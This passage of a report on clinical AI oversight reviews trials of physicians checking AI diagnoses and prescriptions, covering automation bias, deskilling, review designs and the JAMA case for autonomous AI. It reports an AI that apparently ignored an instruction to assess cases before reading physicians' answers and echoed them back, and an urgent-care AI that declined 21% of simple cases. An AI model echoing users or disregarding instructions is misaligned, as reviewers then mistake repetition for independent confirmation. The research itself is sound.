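Several researchers have tested physicians on vignettes, or written descriptions of a patient. The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), recruited 50 US physicians in November and December 2023. Half were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half to use the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

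Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). In an exploratory comparison, the researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone three times. It scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access (interval 2 to 30).

Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested management reasoning, meaning choices about treatment and further tests. Researchers randomised 92 physicians and gave them five cases. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 that researchers built in response to the first trial, designed to collaborate with clinicians on a diagnosis.

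McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 internal medicine physicians and a further-trained version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted how often the correct diagnosis appeared in a list of up to ten. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, gives their results alongside those of both GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues.

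| Study and model | Task | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4 | Management reasoning score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, custom GPT-4 | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on workflow | 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025, PaLM 2 | Correct diagnosis in top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

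The model alone has the highest score in every row, but the size of its lead varies. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored almost as high as the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the difference between the model and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. Adding a physician therefore does not always lower the score by much.

In the McDuff study, physicians working with the model scored 51.7%, but they would have scored 59.1% if each had simply copied the model's list. They must therefore have lost at least about one in eight of the model's correct answers, and more if they also added correct diagnoses that it had missed. This calculation assumes that each physician saw the same list that was graded for the model's own score, but a physician who asks the model different questions may get different answers.

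None of these trials closely resembles case-by-case review. Physicians in the first Goh trial could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked in a chat window, rather than being given a finished answer to approve or reject, and 14 of the 50 had used the software once or never. The researchers who ran GPT-4 alone had refined their prompt beforehand. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists poor prompting, sticking to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions as possible reasons for the small benefit, but the trial tested none of them.

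The scoring may also favour software. Under the Goh rubric, a physician who recognises a disease at once but doesn't write down every supporting finding loses points. GPT-4 can write out an exhaustive answer in seconds. The rubric's limit of three diagnoses and three next steps only partly offsets this advantage.

The highest-profile recent results come from tests of newer models working without physicians. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, April 2026) describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, five of which used o1-preview, from September 2024. On 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. On the five management cases from the second Goh trial, it scored 89% in the published version, compared with 34% for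 physicians using their usual references.

The sixth experiment used records from real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full o1 model, from December 2024, and two attending physicians each suggested diagnoses at three points in a patient's stay. At triage, when staff knew least, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses and could rarely tell whether a human or an AI had written them.

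These experiments provide evidence about e, the AI's own error rate. None included a group of physicians who reviewed o1's output, so they can't be used to estimate c or f. Brodeur and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for studies of how people and models work together.

### The argument that physicians will make AI worse

In August 2026, the journal *JAMA* published the most prominent case against routine review. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians or physician-AI teams in cognitive tasks. Their reasoning has four steps:

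1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and reliance on it threatens physicians' own skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
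4. Physicians who try to correct a superior AI, whether in the loop or on it, are therefore likely to worsen its performance.

They support the first step with a wide range of studies, which Medical Economics summarises. Physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations rated AMIE above human doctors at taking a history. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, though those physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

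Of these studies, the insulin trial gives the strongest evidence about care, because it involved real patients and measured something close to a health outcome. It is also the narrowest, because adjusting a dose towards a target is a much more limited task than diagnosing an illness.

The third step rests largely on the Vaccaro meta-analysis and the 52-study review. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's corrections are more likely to introduce errors than remove them. At that accuracy, the physician in the table above would raise the error rate from one per 1,000 to about 30 per 1,000, which supports his argument.

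But the AI accuracy reported in the studies that Emanuel and his co-authors cite is far below 99.9%. For example, o3's first diagnosis was wrong in 40% of cases. Reviewers therefore have plenty of mistakes to find, but the experiments with hotel reviews and hard diagnostic cases suggest that they often can't recognise them. Better information or training could help physicians do so, but no amount of training would make it easy to improve on an AI that is almost never wrong, which is the problem Emanuel describes in the interview.

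The claim about physicians on the loop also goes beyond the evidence. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people nearly always made the final decision on each case. A supervisor who intervenes only in an emergency would override the AI far less often, and few of the pooled experiments tested anything like such an arrangement.

Vaccaro and colleagues don't take their own data to mean that combining people and AI is a bad idea. They urge researchers to look for better ways of doing it, such as giving each the parts of a task that it does best. Only three of their 106 experiments tested such a fixed division of labour, and the average gain was positive but not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, division of labour was associated with better results, although the researchers caution that such comparisons don't show cause and effect.

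Some evidence also suggests that physicians know things that models miss. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that used over 2,000 vignettes and 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians. Researchers had five language models produce their own lists, then used an algorithm to combine the answers. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. This weakens the third step as a general rule. But it doesn't justify case-by-case review, because the algorithm combined the answers and no physician could overrule a model.

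#### Caveats and interests

Emanuel and colleagues expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, quotes their conclusion that the prospect "is unsettling but seems probable". They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and they cite a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features. Language models still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people.

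Two of the essay's four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, whose o3 model supplied one of the results, and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company where Neal is chief executive. One of the four authors has also co-written a proposal to license clinical AI. All of this is a reason to check which studies the essay selects and how far it generalises from them, though it doesn't refute the argument.

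### The replies, and what happened with real patients

Some of the replies don't address whether review reduces errors. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many would not, and their preference matters, but it is not evidence that a physician's review makes the AI's decisions safer. Southwick reports a more direct objection from the cardiologist Eric Topol, who said the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven" because the studies did not test real-world medicine.

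#### Curated facts

A vignette gives the model facts that somebody has already gathered and sorted. The cases in the first Goh trial included the history, examination and test results, and the researchers had edited them for the trial. But in the lisinopril case, nobody gave the AI the decisive fact.

The AI probably makes more errors with real patients than on vignettes, which leaves more for a reviewer to catch. The physician may also catch a larger share of them, because she can phone the patient, order a blood test or notice that someone looks ill. These are her most likely ways of finding something the AI missed, and vignettes don't allow them. She also loses this advantage in real care if she reviews only the AI's summary.

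The emergency-department experiment with o1 partly answers the objection because it used unedited hospital records. But it gave the model only text and asked for second opinions on diagnosis, whereas emergency doctors must also decide who needs treatment first and whom to send home. An electronic letter about the *Science* paper, which allenlimd reproduces in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, quotes the researchers' warning that existing tests may overstate how well AI performs on "messy" clinical data.

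An AI may also decline to decide the hardest real cases. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a comparison of AI and physicians in virtual urgent care, where the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases even though the researchers had selected simple complaints. This caution may be good for patients, but it means that the AI's accuracy on the other 79% doesn't show what would happen if a clinic made it decide every case.

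#### Better processes, similar outcomes

Ranji (2026) also objects, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that most studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes, such as whether clinicians follow a guideline, rather than patient outcomes. In past efforts to improve care, hospitals have often improved process measures without improving outcomes. A review of 140 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, likewise found that researchers usually relied on short-term task scores.

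Ranji's example is a large randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 103 officers a tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. It read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

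*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study in the same network, examined 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI more highly. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

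The trial supports Ranji's warning about process measures. It does not test the *JAMA* argument, because no patient received care from the AI alone. A direct test would compare AI decisions that take effect immediately with AI decisions that a clinician reviews first, and follow the patients in both groups. None of the trials described here made this comparison.

#### Rare and severe errors

An average score can also hide the most serious errors. In one of the o1-preview experiments, the model earned a perfect score for written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But when Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which could kill a patient if missed, the model and the physicians had each listed at triage, the model's lead was not statistically significant.

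The commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also cites NOHARM, a 2025 test of 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's scores on other tests of medical knowledge predicted its safety only moderately well.

Small studies can miss rare, dangerous errors. If an AI makes a particular mistake in 1% of cases, a study of 76 patients has a 47% chance of including no examples of it. Even the Kenyan trial, with thousands of patients, recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions across both groups. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in events like these would take more than 100,000 patients.

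Rare severe errors strengthen the case for review only if clinicians catch them. The studies above don't provide a separate catch rate for dangerous errors, which would be needed to judge this.

#### Measuring both rates

The Kenyan trial comes closest to showing how clinicians sort good advice from bad in real care. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts, which the AI issued when it classified something in the officer's notes as wrong or harmful. The panel rated 918 pieces of advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe to some degree. The officers rejected 232 outright. Even if those included all 82 neutral or unsafe pieces, the officers rejected at least 150 of the 918 good ones, or 16%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, including many in which the officers followed the advice only in part.

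The 16% figure is not a reliable estimate of the false-override rate for routine review. Red alerts occur only when the AI's output conflicts with a decision the officer has already made, and people are likely to defend their own decisions. The officers may also have known things about the patients that were not in the notes. But the panel judged the AI's output and the clinician's response separately, which a clinic would need to do to estimate c and f.

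Utah requires Doctronic to count how often physicians agree with its AI, but that count alone can't show whether their review reduces errors. The physician whose review raises the error rate from 2% to 3.9% changes 39 of 1,000 renewals, so she agrees with the AI 96% of the time. Suppose another AI errs in 10% of cases, and a physician corrects 40% of its mistakes without spoiling any correct decisions. She also agrees with the AI 96% of the time, but she cuts its error rate to 6%. To tell the two physicians apart, someone with the full medical record would have to examine a sample of the renewals, including those on which the physician and the AI agreed.

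## Why do reviewing clinicians miss AI errors, and what helps them catch more?

Reviewers miss AI errors because they trust the AI too much, or because they lack the information, time or skill to check it. Several experiments have measured misplaced trust, but much less is known about the effect of time pressure.

### Automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

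| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of AI errors each group caught. The very experienced group caught more than twice as many as the inexperienced group but still missed more than half.

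These catch rates may not hold in a clinic. Radiologists might try harder when a real patient could be harmed. But they might become less watchful with an AI that is wrong once in several hundred images, rather than three times in ten.

Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusually confident experts could account for the difference.

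An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The lisinopril renewal contains this kind of error, since nothing in the AI's summary would draw a physician's attention to the patient's kidneys.

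Language models raise a further worry because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

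About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered them by an average of about 28 points per case. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. It does show that physicians with this training could still be misled by bad advice they were free to ignore.

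*Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment, in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of deferring to advice when unsure.

Evidence from ordinary care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of automated heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial. A statistical classifier could barely tell from physicians' clinical notes whether they had help from a chatbot called PreA, so the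 physicians were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But this comparison doesn't measure what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Explanations that fail to expose a bad model

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they can't see where it came from, explaining the advice should help them catch errors. The FDA's test for decision support depends on this idea.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether showing clinicians what influenced an AI model's prediction helps them catch its errors. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that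 had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The small improvement was not statistically significant.

A partial explanation can even be harmful. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato on how much physicians should learn about a model's reasoning. Physicians who received a lot of accurate information did better than the model alone. They did worse than the model when they received only a little accurate information, or a lot of information that was only somewhat accurate.

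One reason is that many explanations only approximate the model's computation. Software generates them after the model has made its prediction, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. For a prescription renewal, "blood pressure stable, no side effects reported" is a persuasive reason to approve, even if the patient forgot to mention her kidney problems. "No kidney test on file since March" would be more useful, because the physician could act on it.

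### Too little time to check

Clinicians often find it easier to accept an AI's output than to reject it, so a busy doctor can have good reasons to go along with one she doubts. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who does a thyroid ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

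The effort needed to check an AI's output depends on the task. During a colonoscopy, detection software marks a spot on the screen, and the endoscopist can look at it straight away. In a trial with 685 patients, this kind of help raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, can take almost as much reasoning as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. No trial has tested that explanation, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

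Most experiments give clinicians far more time than a busy clinic would. Physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' trial of collaborative diagnosis, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The clinic that schedules 200 renewals an hour allows 18 seconds for each. None of the experiments described here varied the time per case or the number of consecutive approvals, so they can't show how quickly the catch rate falls as the workload grows.

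A long run of correct outputs may make errors even harder to catch. If the AI errs in 2% of renewals, a physician who reviews 200 an hour will see about four errors an hour. If it errs in 0.1%, she will see about one in a thousand renewals, or one every five hours. Vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, so she could be less prepared to catch the remaining errors when the AI is safer.

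### Deskilling

A reviewer also needs enough skill to notice an error without help. Deskilling is the loss of this unaided skill through reliance on AI.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for a decline in endoscopists' unassisted detection at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI detection software for colonoscopy. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

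Lower detection matters to patients because an adenoma that an endoscopist overlooks stays in place. But the study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, and the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences and still found lower detection after exposure to AI. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

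A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

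| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after exposure to AI. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure (confidence interval 11% to 47% lower). The intervals overlap, so both studies could be consistent with a modest loss of skill.

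The studies also measured different things. In the 685-patient trial, much of the detection software's benefit came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less. The Norwegian researchers did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they could have missed a loss of attention to the smallest growths. The AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian endoscopists' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

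Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence conflicts and comes from only one procedure. Neither study measured whether endoscopists became worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, which is the skill review depends on. The studies also don't settle whether physicians lose skill at diagnosis or prescribing.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion", while Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School calls it "automation neglect". *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises his team's randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average.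 The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the output too little weight.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) shows the same problem with a newer model. For difficult kidney cases, clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5, a model from August 2025. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. If the suggestions were as good as GPT-5's own test answers, clinicians left at least a quarter of its correct answers unused. In this trial, they lost more by ignoring correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones, as they rarely changed a correct answer of their own to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

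A remedy for too much trust can easily make this second problem worse. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 renewals wrong. A physician corrects 20 of those and wrongly changes 19 correct ones, leaving 49 errors. After her clinic warns everyone that the AI makes mistakes, she corrects 30 errors but wrongly changes about 48 correct renewals, leaving about 68 errors. The warning made her more willing to override the AI, but no better at telling which renewals were wrong.

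Suppose the clinic had told her instead that the AI is right 95% of the time. She might override it less often, correcting 10 errors and making 5 correct renewals wrong. Only 45 errors would remain, but 40 would be the AI's original mistakes, which could include the most dangerous ones.

Better information can help reviewers miss fewer of the AI's errors and wrongly change fewer of its correct decisions. If the clinic showed the reviewer recent kidney tests and hospital letters, she might correct 30 errors and wrongly change only 19 correct renewals, leaving 39 errors. Any test of a remedy therefore has to measure both rates.

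### Designs meant to improve review

#### Committing to a judgment first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may anchor on it, meaning that her judgment shifts towards the AI's. An obvious remedy is to have her write down her own answer first.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. The AI was the team's custom version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its answer first scored 85% overall, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But physicians who answered first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly.

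This result is less surprising because the AI scored about 90% on its own, which means anchoring on its answer usually helped. The researchers did not plant errors, so their trial can't show whether committing to an answer first protects clinicians when the AI is wrong. Committing first might help them catch more AI errors but still lower their average score, because they would hold on to more of their own mistakes.

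Clinicians who committed to their own answer first did use the AI's advice. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

#### Independent assessments and a summary of differences

Everett and colleagues also wanted the physician and the AI to assess each case independently. The AI would then produce a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A reviewer could focus on the disagreements instead of rereading everything.

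Physicians did better with this system than with conventional resources, but the trial had no group that used the AI without the summary, so it doesn't measure the summary's effect. The first trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and ordinary GPT-4, found almost no benefit, which suggests the new design may have helped. But 32% of the physicians in the first trial were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, according to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*.

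The assessments were also not independent. Physicians who committed first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it appears to have used them anyway. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In matched cases where the AI had not seen the physician's answers, its list included all three 3% of the time.

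Giving the AI a physician's answer before it assesses the case could make review worse, because the physician may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it has only repeated her view. A clinic could avoid this by running the AI before she enters her answer.

#### Signals about which outputs to doubt

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that varied from case to case. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points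 higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence for a remedy against automation bias, but it needs a follow-up. Half the recommendations were wrong, so general suspicion of the AI could have raised scores in the trial but would lower them in a clinic where the AI is usually right. The average score does not separate the effect on wrong recommendations from the effect on correct ones. The signal also works only if the other models detect the error. If they all use the same incomplete dispensing record for the woman on lisinopril, they might all give her renewal a green light.

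Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work by uncertainty. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. In his team's research, AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, and uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse. The summary of his proposal reports no trial of the whole arrangement.

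#### Planted errors and practice without AI

Researchers planted errors in the mammography and Pakistani trials to study automation bias. A clinic could do the same to measure its reviewers' vigilance. It would add a few prescription renewals with known mistakes to the physician's queue, count how many she corrected, and make sure none reached a pharmacy. If she caught about half of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Someone would have to check about 10,000 renewals against the full record to find 100 natural errors from an AI that errs in 1% of cases.

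The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, including omissions, and be rare enough not to make reviewers unusually alert. The clinic would also need outputs it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. None of the studies described here tested whether planting errors in routine work improves review.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, takes a related idea from aviation. It describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots had set up the automatic throttle wrongly and relied on it to control their speed until the plane was too slow to fly. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly manually in suitable conditions, and European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

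The group proposes that clinicians likewise do a minimum amount of work without AI, practise with simulated AI failures and have "surprise breaks" from the software. Hospitals would also track clinicians' unaided performance, as the UK's diabetic eye-screening programme already does for the people who grade its images. The group reports no measurements of how these proposals affect the number of AI errors that clinicians catch.

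Ong and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the comparison. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its maximum crosswind, but generative AI has no equally clear boundary, so a clinician may not know when to take over.

#### An AI that checks the clinician

A clinic can have the AI review the clinician's decisions, instead of asking the clinician to review the AI's. The idea dates back to at least 1983, when Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted a medical advice program to critique a physician's plan. Penda Health, a primary care network in Kenya, now does this with AI Consult, the traffic-light tool for clinical officers. The network's first study found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the tool, but the later randomised trial found no clear reduction in treatment failure. Both studies used models from before 2026.

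This design avoids some automation bias because the officer decides before she sees the advice. It also makes it easier for her to reject good advice, as officers in the randomised trial sometimes did, and a green signal might reassure an officer who has missed something. Because she still sees every patient, the design saves little of her time. It can improve care where clinicians make the decisions, but it does not show how people should oversee an AI that renews prescriptions.

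### Can clinicians be the failsafe?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot be relied on to catch the errors developers miss. They say "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, which is more than the EU's AI Act and US device law require, but their main point doesn't depend on this. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to catch whatever the developer missed assumes a high catch rate, but in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

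An individual doctor who sees one alert at a time also can't detect some failures, such as a high rate of missed cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Review can still prevent a lot of harm, but a physician who catches half the dangerous errors is a poor failsafe because the other half reach patients.

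In a commentary summarised by Duke Health, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say that effective review requires knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the purchase of an AI system until its retirement.

For the physician reviewing lisinopril renewals, knowledge would include knowing that the AI sees dispensing records but not hospital letters. Time would mean enough room in her schedule to look for those letters. She would have authority if her clinic accepted a refusal without a long justification, and she could intervene in practice if she were able to stop the prescription before the pharmacy filled it.

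The conditions are sensible, but meeting them would not guarantee that reviewers catch errors reliably. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, more than 12 minutes per case and complete freedom to reject the AI's advice, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Duke's summary cites no trial that measured the effect of meeting all four conditions.

Price is more doubtful that hospitals can provide suitable reviewers. He argues that designers and regulators tend to imagine a well-trained physician with plenty of time, and that a system designed for such a physician may fail without one. Small or poorly funded hospitals are the least likely to have one, although their patients could gain the most from AI that provides specialist skills.

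He also notes that people disagree about what a reviewer is for. A designer may want her to improve average accuracy, while a patient wants her to put his own interests first, or does not want a machine to decide about him. A reviewer who misses many of the AI's errors could still serve that last purpose well, but a hospital should not count her as a safety measure.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that, in the short term, Price wants hospitals to give reviewers clear, limited roles and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. A developer who expected an expert to catch the system's mistakes would then have to show how it performs without one.

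## What has happened where AI acts without a clinician reviewing every case?

Where AI acts without a clinician reviewing every case, it usually does one narrow task, such as grading a photograph of the retina. Chatbots may offer health information or coaching without review, but they have had much less freedom to decide about care. Even in Utah's prescription pilot, no report published by mid-October 2026 shows that physicians have stopped reviewing prescriptions for any group of drugs. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 US developers, clinicians and researchers about health-care "agents", AI systems that companies market as able to act independently. They found that people oversee almost everything these systems do, because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability.

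### Narrow devices

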